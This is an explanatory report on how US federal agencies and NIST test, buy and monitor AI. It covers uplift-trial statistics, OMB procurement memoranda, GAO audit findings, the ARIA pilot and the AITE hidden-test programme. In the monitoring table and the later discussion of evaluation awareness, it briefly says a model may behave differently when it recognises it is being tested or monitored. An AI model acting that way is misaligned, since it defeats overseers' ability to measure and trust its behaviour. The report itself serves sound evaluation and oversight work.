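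The tester then has to decide what the *control group*, the 50 people without the model, may use. If they get nothing, the study compares the model with no resources, which will exaggerate the danger, since a real attacker can search the web. If they get a search engine, the study measures what the model adds to search. If they get last year's model, it measures what the new release adds. The results of these comparisons can easily differ. The control group also has to follow the rules, which is harder than it used to be because search engines now often display AI-written answers above their results.

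The choice of participants limits what the study can show. A finding about novices does not apply to professional hackers, who may gain less because they already know the methods, or more because they can tell when the model is wrong. Volunteers who have never used an agent may get little out of it on their first day, so a tester who gives them no training could underestimate what a patient attacker would achieve in a month. This is also an elicitation problem, but the tester has to draw out the best performance from a person and a model together.

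Tasks are difficult to choose when the subject is dangerous. A tester can build a practice server for hacking tasks, but cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing a safe microbe with similar techniques, or test only the planning. The further the substitute is from the real task, the weaker the conclusion. For example, an expert may rate a written plan as excellent even though its author could not carry it out in a laboratory.

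Finally, the tester should choose the main outcome before the trial starts, because a tester who records ten outcomes and then reports the most striking one will often find uplift where there is none. Breaking into the server is a clear outcome, but the study will reveal very little if almost nobody in either group manages it. Partial credit for each step gives more information, though a model could raise scores by helping people through the first three steps and still leave them stuck at the fourth. Anyone who marks the work should not know which participants had the model.

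Now suppose that 10 of the 50 people in the control group succeed (20%), and 17 of the 50 with the model do (34%). The estimated uplift is 14 percentage points. A journalist could also say that the model made success 70% more likely, which is the same result and sounds much worse. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 50) = 8.8 points

The 95% margin of error is therefore about 17 points, so the confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +31 points. The data are compatible with a model that slightly hinders attackers and with one that more than doubles their success rate.

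The trial therefore cannot settle the question. A developer might truthfully announce that it found "no statistically significant uplift", but it would be wrong to conclude that the model is safe. If officials had decided beforehand that an uplift of ten points would justify extra safeguards, this trial could not rule out an uplift of that size.

A larger trial would help. If the true success rates are 20% and 34%, a trial with 50 people per group has only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Raising that to the customary 80% would take roughly 155 people per group, or about 310 in all. At the same success rates, the interval would then run from about 4 to 24 points, which is good evidence that the model helps but gives only a rough idea of how much. Recruiting, paying and supervising 310 people for a day each is expensive, and the developer may have released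 another model by the time the results are ready.

A human uplift study can use fewer people if each person works both with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, used this design with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether its programmer could use AI tools. Comparing each programmer's work with and without AI removes much of the variation that comes from differences in skill.

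The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks for which they could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. If the researchers had relied on a questionnaire, they would have reported that AI saved substantial time. An agency that asks its caseworkers whether a new AI tool saves time could be misled in the same way.

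The slowdown is weak evidence about programming in December 2026, because the tools are nearly two years old and the participants knew their own code unusually well, which left less for an AI to add. The study also had only 16 participants, so its result applies better to programmers like them than to programmers in general. The study's design is more useful to agencies than its result, since the AI Action Plan also calls for NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. The design would suit the cyberattack trial less well, because a volunteer who learned a technique from the model would still know it when later working alone.

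### Monitoring systems in use

Even good tests before launch describe a system under conditions that may not last. The agency's benefit rules change every year, the vendor updates the model, and the public starts asking about things nobody expected. In March 2026, CAISI published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what makes systems hard to monitor after launch. The report defines monitoring broadly, as any kind of measurement after a system goes into at least partial use.

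The research began before the AI Action Plan existed. CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first had 33 experts from federal agencies, including the Departments of Justice, State and Homeland Security. The second had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 people from the NIST AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report elsewhere gives a total of more than 250. CAISI did not record the sessions, so the report's quotations come from notes and are nearly, but not exactly, word for word.

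Alongside the workshops, the team reviewed published research. They started with five papers suggested by CAISI specialists, followed the references to reach 23, and ended with 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. Staff drafted a set of monitoring categories, used three language models to generate other sets from the papers' abstracts, and revised the result after hearing from workshop participants. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments into the final categories.

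This is a sensible way to find out what practitioners worry about, but it cannot show how common each problem is. The participants were already interested in monitoring, and papers found by following references tend to come from the same circle of researchers. The report gives no figure for how often the two reviewers agreed. Its evidence is also a year and a half old, and AI agents have become far more capable since.

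The six categories are a useful list of things to watch. The middle column below applies them to the benefits agency's chatbot, and the last column gives some of the problems Rao and colleagues found.

| Category | What the agency might watch | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether answers stay correct as rules and models change | Live questions come without an answer key |
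| Operations | Outages and slow replies | Records are scattered across several computer systems |
| Human factors | Whether people understand the answers and trust them too much | Researchers know little about how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour |
| Security | Attempts to manipulate the chatbot or extract personal data | A model may behave differently when it recognises monitoring |
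| Compliance | Privacy law and the vendor's terms of use | Rules change often and differ from place to place |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether fewer eligible people claim | A harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not appear in any single complaint |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The people who run AI systems seem to worry more about how the public uses them than one would expect from the literature.

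One problem across all six categories is a lack of trusted guidelines or standards. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants also did not know which commercial monitoring tools were good, or whether anyone had assessed them. Part of the difficulty is that each use needs its own measures, so it is hard to build one tool for everybody.

Information is another problem. The company that develops a model often does not know how its customers use it, while the customers cannot see how the model works or when it has changed. Nobody runs a central place for reporting AI incidents, and the existing databases each use their own criteria. Companies have little reason to volunteer bad news about their products. Some organisations do not even know which AI systems their staff use, because employees turn to personal accounts. (CAISI has since issued separate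 practices for incidents that happen during training and evaluation.)

Privacy makes monitoring harder, because the best way to learn whether the chatbot misleads people is to read their conversations, which contain details of illness, debt and family breakdown. Removing names helps, but dates and circumstances can still identify someone. Summaries protect people better but reveal less about what went wrong. The agency could ask users for feedback instead, but participants warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy.

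Rao and colleagues also collected questions that practitioners have not agreed on, such as who should do the monitoring, how often, and who has to act when something goes wrong. Suppose an agency buys its chatbot from a vendor, and wrong answers rise because the vendor changed the model. The agency will see the complaints, but only the vendor can fix the cause. If their contract does not cover monitoring, they will be left to argue over these responsibilities after the problem occurs.

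How often an agency should check is partly a statistical question. Suppose a caseworker reads 50 randomly chosen conversations every week, and the chatbot normally gives a wrong answer in 8% of them, or about four a week. If a model update pushes the true rate up to 15%, the caseworker will find seven or eight errors in a typical week. But chance alone will produce a count that high every few months, so one bad week is weak evidence of a change. Over four weeks, the caseworker would expect 16 errors at the old rate and 30 at the new one, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance, so the agency could detect the change in about a month. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much harm the wrong answers do. To detect the change sooner, the agency would have to read more conversations each week.

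NIST AI 800-4 contains no calculations or procedures of this kind. It is mainly useful to agencies as a checklist of what to ask a vendor. NIST can use it mainly to see what guidance people want, since participants repeatedly asked for advice on methods, from field studies to incident monitoring. Federal agencies have a particular reason to want this advice, because the Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum on their use of AI already includes requirements for continuous monitoring.

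### Which needs the documents meet, and who could follow them

The TEVV-Athlon framework mainly addresses validity, one of the eight needs behind researchers' complaints about AI evaluation, because it requires an organisation to state what it wants to know before it picks a test. It also encourages tests of whole systems in realistic settings, since a field trial can serve as an event.

Uplift studies and monitoring mainly help show whether test results carry over to real use. An uplift study measures what people achieve with a model, so memorising a benchmark does not improve the model's result unless the memorised material also helps people do the task. Monitoring addresses evaluation awareness most directly, because it observes the real conversations that a test can only imitate. It does not remove the problem completely, because a model might also recognise signs of monitoring. Neither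 method replaces good benchmarks, because both are slow and monitoring detects a fault only after members of the public have encountered it.

An agency without specialist staff could follow some of this advice. Its managers can state the decision they face and the harm they fear, which is most of the first stage of a TEVV-Athlon, and they are better placed to do this than any outside expert. Caseworkers can write questions, interview visitors and read conversations. The second and fourth stages are harder because someone has to know that a 200-question test and a 60-person trial measure different things, and to notice when a result could be due to chance. An agency that lacks such a person may well treat the four stages as a form to fill in, as Marks fears.

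Monitoring tasks also differ in the expertise they need. Reading 50 conversations a week takes patience and knowledge of the benefit rules, but no training in AI. It takes engineers to combine records from several computer systems, or to work out whether a rise in errors came from the model or from a change in the questions. Workshop participants said it was difficult to hire experts and to train existing employees. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Rao and colleagues also cite earlier research that found many federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms.

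A small agency should probably not run an uplift trial by itself. It would need a statistician, several hundred participants and approval for research on human subjects. One workshop participant complained that approval can take months, even for a study that is exempt from the usual rules for such research. Several agencies with similar chatbots could share one trial, or an agency could introduce its chatbot in ten randomly chosen offices before the rest and compare the two groups. The second option takes little extra work because the agency has to introduce the chatbot gradually anyway, but the agency has to plan the comparison before the launch, since there is no comparison group once every office has the chatbot.

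## How federal agencies test the AI they buy

NIST's guides are voluntary, but federal agencies must test some of the AI they buy and use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, set this requirement in two memoranda on 3 April 2025, more than three months before the AI Action Plan. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it. The testing requirements in both memoranda exclude national security systems and the intelligence agencies.

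In December 2025, OMB issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which carries out the president's order on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in language models. Agencies need not apply it to models they get under a free, open-source licence, but OMB advises them to check such models before use.

All three memoranda were probably still in force in December 2026. OMB's list of memoranda in early July included them and no newer one on AI. In late August, another agency was still advising on which hiring tools need the extra scrutiny that M-25-21 requires for riskier uses. The table follows an AI system through an agency under these rules. USAi is a platform run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for other agencies.

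| Step | Memorandum | Testing duty | Resource that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the market | M-25-22 | Agencies should seek realistic demonstrations and tests, where practicable | USAi, where staff can try several models |
| Choosing a vendor | M-25-22 | Agencies must test the proposed systems, as far as practicable | NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing |
| Signing the contract | M-25-22 | The terms must let the agency evaluate the system regularly | GSA's standard contract clause |
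| Before use | M-25-21 | Agencies must test high-impact AI and assess its effects | NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework |
| During use | M-25-21 | Agencies must keep monitoring high-impact AI | NIST's survey of monitoring problems |

### Selection

Under M-25-22, a benefits office that wants a model to summarise 60-page claim files, for example, brings together staff who know about areas such as purchasing, privacy, law and computer security to list what could go wrong. They also judge early on whether the system will be high-impact, because bidders need to know what documents the agency will ask them for.

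Once the bids arrive, the office must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". It could run its 300 closed claims through each bidder's model, preferably on its own network, where OMB suggests that agencies consider building a test environment. But an office with little time and no data scientist could argue that hardly any testing was practicable. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative arm, lists testing before award among the steps OMB encourages, although the memorandum uses the word "must". If auditors read the requirement as a suggestion, purchasing officers may well do the same.

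Agencies get some AI without selecting it. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor also offered a chatbot that wasn't in the stated requirements. An agency in that position has nothing to test the chatbot against. M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

### The contract

A contract can prevent an agency from testing a system after buying it. To meet its deadlines, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to order a generative AI tool that helped communities plan for disasters. FEMA officials told GAO that the contract's terms did not let them require testing after the award.

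M-25-22 is meant to prevent this. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months, and vendors must provide the necessary access and time. The agency must use test data that it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in practice, and the vendor should not be able to see it. Bean and colleagues recommend the same defence against contamination.

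Together, the two April memoranda only partly protect an agency's test data from vendors. When an agency cannot examine a model's code or data, M-25-21 lets it test by sending questions to the service and observing the answers, or by giving its evaluation data to the vendor and getting results back. The second method shows the vendor the test. Even with the first, the questions pass through the vendor's computers if the vendor hosts the model. M-25-22 does require contracts to ban vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. The benefits office should still hold back some of its files for later tests.

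GSA has since written a standard clause for contracts that involve large language models, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government reserves the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation after public comment.

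According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor could not use its ordinary terms to block these assessments. GSA planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that other agencies order from. The clause applies to AI-enabled document tools as well as chatbots, so it may cover some products that M-25-22 exempts.

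An agency benefits from the right to run assessments only if it has assessments to run. Safety and truthfulness are hard to test, and "unsolicited ideological content" is probably harder, because evaluators would first have to agree on which content is ideological.

### High-impact AI

The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, safety, or access to things such as housing, jobs and government services. The definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure and strategic assets. OMB presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, hiring, and deciding who gets federal benefits.

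Whether the claims summariser is high-impact depends largely on whether its output is a "principal basis" for the caseworker's decision, so the same software could be high-impact in one office and not in another. The one-page summary is a principal basis if caseworkers read it instead of the file, but probably not if they use it only to find the right page in the file. Having a caseworker make the decision does not exempt the summariser, because OMB says AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

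The agency's public chatbot is harder to classify. It doesn't make decisions, but OMB's list includes people's "ability to apply for" critical benefits, and someone who gets a wrong answer from it may never apply.

The definition leaves room for interpretation in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that needs more scrutiny. Yet OMB's list includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are compatible if a person actually evaluates the applicants, but they are much harder to reconcile if the AI ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20.

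Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must run tests that reflect the outcomes it expects in the real world, and plan how to reduce the risks. It must also write an impact assessment covering the data, the costs, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the expected benefit compared with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. Other required practices include staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

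The comparison with the existing process is useful because it should lead the benefits office to ask how often caseworkers' own notes miss an important fact. But OMB accepts a qualitative comparison and sets no sample size, benchmark or pass mark, so an agency could test a system on 20 files or 2,000 and claim to have followed the rule.

### Exemptions and waivers

An agency can also conclude that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact. An official explains the reasons in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official every agency must appoint to lead its AI work. The Chief AI Officer can later overrule that conclusion.

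Pilots are exempt from the required practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. A three-month trial of the chatbot in one regional office would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because a small trial is one of the best tests an agency can run. But OMB does not define "limited", so an agency could keep extending a pilot.

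A waiver lets an agency use high-impact AI without following one or more required practices. The Chief AI Officer must base it on a written risk assessment of the particular system, and must conclude that following the practice would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". After a hurricane, for example, an agency with a backlog of claims might argue that a month of testing would delay urgent payments. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that it is still valid.

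Chief AI Officers have a reason to grant waivers because they are also responsible for promoting AI in their agencies. The main safeguard is that each agency must publish a summary of every waiver, and of every decision that a listed use is not high-impact, with the justification, unless law or government-wide policy prevents it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the required practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. Most agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses every year and a compliance plan every two years. These documents can show which uses an agency considers high-impact and which practices it has waived. They do not have to include test results, and OMB does not require agencies to publish their impact assessments.

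The lists have also had gaps. When GAO used them to choose purchases to study, it had to check with officials whether agencies had correctly linked AI uses to contracts. GAO also learned from one agency's leaders about an AI use that was missing from the public list.

### Checks after deployment

M-25-21 requires agencies to keep testing high-impact AI and to have people review it periodically, where feasible. The checks should be able to detect changes in the system, its data and how people use it. OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors either to meet a performance standard before releasing a new version or to go back to the old version if the new one fails.

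According to Will, GSA's clause gives vendors seven days to notify the government of a material change that makes a model more biased, less safe, less truthful or worse at its tasks. In the earlier monitoring example, a caseworker needed about a month to detect that an update had made the chatbot worse. Prompt notice could save most of that month, but only if the vendor knew about the decline. A vendor tests on its own questions, and an update that raises the model's average score on them could still make it worse at explaining disability benefits.

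Agencies therefore also need to test the new version themselves before the vendor retires the old one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, recommends copying GSA's clause because it combines notice of changes, access to the successor model, and the buyer's own tests.

### The agreement between CAISI and GSA

On 18 March 2026, CAISI and GSA announced an agreement, centred on USAi, to improve AI testing for federal buyers. According to GSA, CAISI would provide tools and advice on methods. It would help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests "within real federal workflows". The two would also write evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

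NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards, in line with agencies' "distinct missions and operations", a phrase from the AI Action Plan's first action. The agreement is specifically for federal agencies, so it responds to that action more directly than NIST's draft benchmark guide does.

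If caseworkers used the summariser through USAi on live claims, for example, evaluators could record how often caseworkers corrected a summary, how often they went back to the full file, and whether they decided claims faster. A model that scored 92% on the closed files might save no time if caseworkers still reread every file because they did not trust the summaries.

The promised guidelines and checklists do not appear to be public. The Wilson Center's review, which covers events through late August 2026, lists USAi among the clearest results of the plan's innovation pillar but does not mention them. GSA may have shared some material privately, since OMB told it to build an online collection of purchasing resources that is open only to executive-branch agencies. When the agreement was announced, FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that GSA had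 not answered questions about how it currently evaluated AI, what the scoring rubric would be, or whether it would publish the results.

GSA's testing programme is one of the better documented in the government. Officials told GAO that they run performance tests on leading models and repeat them over time. They use the results to judge whether a new version is worth its price, which is often much higher. They also run reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts.

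Suppose an old model answers 88% of staff questions correctly at one cent each, and a new one answers 91% at four cents. Over 100,000 questions, the new model costs $3,000 more and makes 3,000 fewer mistakes, so GSA would pay $1 to avoid each mistake. That is well worth paying if a mistake wastes ten minutes of an employee's time, but not if employees spot most mistakes immediately. GSA would also need a test of about 969 questions, by Miller's formula, to be confident in the three-point difference. GAO does not report which tests GSA uses, how many questions they contain or how the models scored, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are good enough for these decisions.

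### What auditors found

GAO studied 13 AI purchases at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA), examined 44 contracts and other agreements, and interviewed officials at the Commerce Department. All five agencies were short of technical experts, and their officials had difficulty working out how to test AI before and after buying it. Staff on a VA project that helps assess benefit claims, for example, struggled to write good criteria for comparing bids. NIST officials said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist because AI services vary so much.

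Some agencies tested AI well but kept no record of what they had learned. VA tried a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, then dropped it in January 2023, before full use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. But officials did not document the lessons, which could have helped with VA's several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

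FEMA had a similar problem with a model that assessed storm damage from aerial images. Staff noticed that it had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

The Defense Department's Maven programme uses AI to find potential targets in images. Its first contracts lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to account. For follow-on contracts, they wrote performance requirements and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. A civilian agency could do the same, though paying several vendors for trials is practical only when the eventual purchase is large.

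None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO studied had a policy requiring staff to record such lessons. GAO recommended that each adopt one, and all four agreed. Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026, but that month GAO still listed all four recommendations as open.

GAO's 13 cases are not a representative sample, and they mostly show how agencies bought AI before the current rules. The agreements date from September 2018 to February 2025, while M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued after late September 2025, and to renewals from then on. The audit shows why agencies needed testing rules, but it was too early to assess whether those rules work.

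### Do agencies use CAISI's results?

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, used only public records and counted 61 of the plan's 103 recommendations (59%) as completed or partly completed. It does not explain how much progress counts as partial, and "completed" means that an agency produced a public document or programme, even if nobody has shown that it helps. The government may have done secret work on some of the 33 recommendations that the center could not verify.

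The Wilson Center found that CAISI was regularly publishing tests of AI models, but found no public record of how agencies used the results in purchasing or other decisions. It suggested that confusion in the AI industry about the relevance of benchmarks could explain this.

Some evidence supports that explanation. Officials at every agency GAO interviewed were unsure how to test AI, and GSA wanted CAISI's help with interpreting benchmarks. But GSA still used its own tests to compare models and prices, and Maven still ran trials before larger purchases. Uncertainty about testing also cannot explain why an agency that did use CAISI's findings would leave no public trace of doing so.

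I think other explanations are at least as good. The three CAISI evaluations named by the Wilson Center are all of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3), while OMB tells agencies to buy American AI where they can. An agency choosing between two American models would learn little from these evaluations. A report on a Chinese model might persuade an agency not to use it, but no contract would record that decision.

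Agencies also have little reason to disclose which evaluations they relied on. OMB does not require it, and GAO found that agencies often fail to record such information even for their own use. The government also deliberately keeps some of its AI work confidential. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of a new safety process between the White House and AI companies remained secret.

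Purchasing files would show which explanation is right, but outsiders rarely see them. OMB could find out more easily by asking agencies, in the annual list of AI uses, which outside evaluations they consulted and whether those evaluations changed their decisions.

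## Testbeds and protected test data

To test AI properly, an agency needs a place to run the tests and test material that developers have not already seen. The word "testbed" can mean either a working site, such as a farm or a stretch of road, where researchers try out AI on real jobs, or a secure facility where testers run models on material that the models' developers cannot see. The AI Action Plan's testbed action, assigned to the Department of Energy and NSF, concerns working sites. NIST has built a secure facility, but it fits better under the plan's action on measurement science.

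### NSF's planning grants

In early August 2025, about two weeks after the plan came out, NSF announced over $2 million in planning grants for "AI-ready test beds" and presented them as carrying out the plan. The programme predates the plan, so NSF would probably have made these grants anyway. NSF's *Planning Grants to Create Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Ready Test Beds*, a letter inviting researchers to apply, cites President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and applications closed on 13 November 2024.

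The letter invited proposals for "living labs" where researchers could study harms to people and communities, check for risks to privacy and fairness, and practise red-teaming. The plan shifts the purpose slightly, putting more weight on building prototypes and bringing them to market, though a good test site could support both kinds of work.

The table lists the four projects that NSF described in its announcement and a fifth, at Iowa State University, from its award records.

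| Lead university | Site | What researchers could try there |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers | COSMOS, a programmable wireless network in West Harlem, New York | AI that manages a wireless network, and networks adapted to carry AI systems |
| Cornell | The university's agricultural test bed | AI that helps farmers use less water and fertiliser |
| Maryland, Baltimore County | TRACE, a planned disaster-response test bed | AI, robots and sensors that help search and rescue teams |
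| Michigan | Mcity 2.0, a test site for automated vehicles | Self-driving cars and drones in complete journeys, including encounters with people |
| Iowa State | Linked farm sites in Iowa, Arizona and Ohio | The same AI methods on different crops, soils and climates |

Each grant could be worth up to $200,000 over two years, so $2 million would cover at least ten projects. The money pays for forming a team, planning the site and how to run it, and collecting some pilot data. According to NSF's award record, *Planning*, Iowa State received the full $200,000 and promised an implementation plan, prototypes and a list of priorities. NSF has not committed to paying for any of the finished test beds.

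Some of the sites, such as COSMOS and Mcity, already existed, but the grants mostly pay for designing what AI researchers would add to them. NSF reported no test results when it announced the awards. A two-year grant from that round would run until about mid-2027, so the teams may still be planning.

None of these five projects concerns healthcare delivery, one of the fields the AI Action Plan names for testbeds. NSF's letter listed healthcare delivery as a possible subject. It also listed social services that several local offices coordinate, which would have suited the benefits agency's chatbot. NSF described only some of the awards, so one of the others may cover healthcare.

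NSF has awarded far more money for a different part of the plan. It gave 20 teams $380 million over four years for a network of automated laboratories, which it also calls a test bed. That averages $19 million per team, or 95 times the largest planning grant. Researchers will use the laboratories to run AI-assisted experiments in fields such as chemistry and biotechnology. They may also learn something about AI, but the main purpose is scientific discovery.

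Several of the automated laboratories involve the Department of Energy's national laboratories, but this is not evidence of progress on the evaluation testbeds. The planning grants come from two NSF directorates, and NSF mentioned no role for the department when it announced them.

### The ARIA pilot

NIST has tried a smaller and more controlled way to test AI with people. Its ARIA programme examines complete applications instead of the models inside them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, November 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

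The applications had to handle one or more of three harmless tasks, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

- **TV Spoilers.** The application discusses a television series without giving away the plot. This represents keeping private or dangerous information from a user.
- **Meal Planner.** It suggests meals that respect the user's diet. This represents the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
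- **Pathfinder.** It helps plan a trip. This represents the risk that AI will state false information confidently.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In *model testing*, staff sent a fixed script of prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application fail, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In *field testing*, ordinary testers pursued their own goals, such as planning a trip they might take, for as long as they liked. The human testers then filled in a questionnaire, and seven trained annotators marked 508 of the conversations.

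One of the annotators' questions was whether the application had broken its rules, either by releasing something forbidden or by withholding something allowed. Of their 741 answers, 185 were yes, 445 were no and 111 were "unable to determine". In a smaller set of judgements that NIST calls calibrated, 49 were yes and 218 were no, a violation rate of 18%. These figures do not measure how often such applications fail ordinary users, because they include deliberate attacks. Marking can be hard even on subjects as simple as television plots and recipes, where annotators could not decide in 15% of their answers.

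NIST combined the evidence into a score from 0 to 10, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), where higher means more risk. The method is a *measurement tree*, in which each score summarises the scores below it. *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on such trees, presents CoRIx as a way to combine kinds of evidence usually reported separately.

For one of the meal planners, the five annotator ratings of the scripted test (9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95) average 6.30. In field testing, annotators scored it 3.56 and users scored it 2.03, an average of 2.80. Its red teaming score was 3.39. The application's overall score is 6.30, the worst of the three levels, and the same rule fits the other two applications whose scores NIST published.

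Taking the worst result is cautious, but it means the field test had no effect on this application's total. The 6.30 comes entirely from a script of eight prompts about a Fourth of July barbecue, one of which asks for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The total alone doesn't show this, but an agency that saw the whole tree could decide for itself that the field test was more relevant, which is the best argument for the method.

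The tree also shows where field testers and expert annotators differed. The field testers saw less risk in the meal planner than the annotators did, which may mean that people miss faults in advice they are happy with. They saw more risk in the TV application, where their score was 5.00 and the annotators' was 3.58. The two groups answered different questions, so these gaps only suggest where to look further.

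NIST warns against comparing the published scores of different applications, because each did a different task. It is still working out how to calculate the scores' margins of error and weight their components. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about which products are safe. It mainly showed that a tester can collect all three kinds of evidence and combine them in a form that others can inspect.

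### How AITE keeps its test data hidden

NIST published the ARIA pilot's prompts along with its results, so a developer could now prepare a meal planner for them. NIST's newer programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), takes the opposite approach and keeps the test data secret. ITL runs it, and NIST (2026) published its road map on 24 July 2026. A test goes through five steps:

1. **A data provider supplies the material.** A laboratory, for example, gives NIST a dataset that outsiders cannot access and a useful task to perform on it.
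2. **NIST publishes a specification.** It describes what the model will receive, what it must return and how the scoring works, but does not include the data.
3. **A model provider submits a model.** Anyone who accepts the participation agreement can do this, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.
4. **NIST runs the test in a closed environment.** It protects both the data and the model as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is not secret but needs safeguarding.
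5. **NIST returns and publishes the scores.** The data provider learns how good models are at its task, and the model provider sees how its model compares with others. The public gets each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty.

This deals with contamination directly, because developers never receive the questions, not even through a model on their own servers.

The first three tasks all involve images. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes each as a basic ability that later tests will build on. The table gives their sizes and the only scores on NIST's *AITE Test Results* page in mid-August 2026. Lower scores are better.

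| Task | Items | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score for blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an image shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Say whether software has correctly identified all the listed variants in part of a human genome | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Say whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | Depends on how NIST weights the two kinds of error |

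The first task involves quantum dots, tiny structures that trap individual electrons and that researchers hope to use to build quantum computers. To set up a dot, a specialist adjusts voltages and reads the resulting diagrams, which takes too long for a machine with thousands of dots. In the test, a model receives a small piece of a diagram and gives a probability for each of the three possibilities.

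The NIST (2026) specification for this test scores an answer by its mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. Suppose an image clearly shows two dots, so the correct answer is 0, 0 and 1. A model that answers 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 scores:

(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) / 3 = 0.02

A model that assigns all its probability to one dot scores (0² + 1² + 1²) / 3, or 0.67. A model that always assigns one third to each possibility never scores worse than 0.22, so the example model's 0.27 is worse than it would get by treating every possibility as equally likely.

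But the model may still have learned something from the images. If it always reported full certainty and the correct answers were all clear, it would score 0.27 by being right about 60% of the time, which is much better than chance. The formula penalizes overconfidence heavily, which suits the task because a laboratory would want to know when the model's answers were uncertain. But the score alone can't distinguish a model that has learned little from one that is overconfident.

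On the genome test, the model did significantly worse than chance. NIST averages the rates of two kinds of error, wrongly answering yes and wrongly answering no, so tossing a coin would score 0.50. Reversing all the model's answers would have improved its score to 0.44. The score for video frames looks excellent, but the results page does not give the weights for missed events and false alarms. If missed events counted for little, a model that always answered "no" would also score well.

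These results show that NIST's equipment works, but they show little about the state of AI. "Example Model 1" is an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025. NIST planned to begin testing submitted models in August 2026, but no results for a named model appear to have been published by early December.

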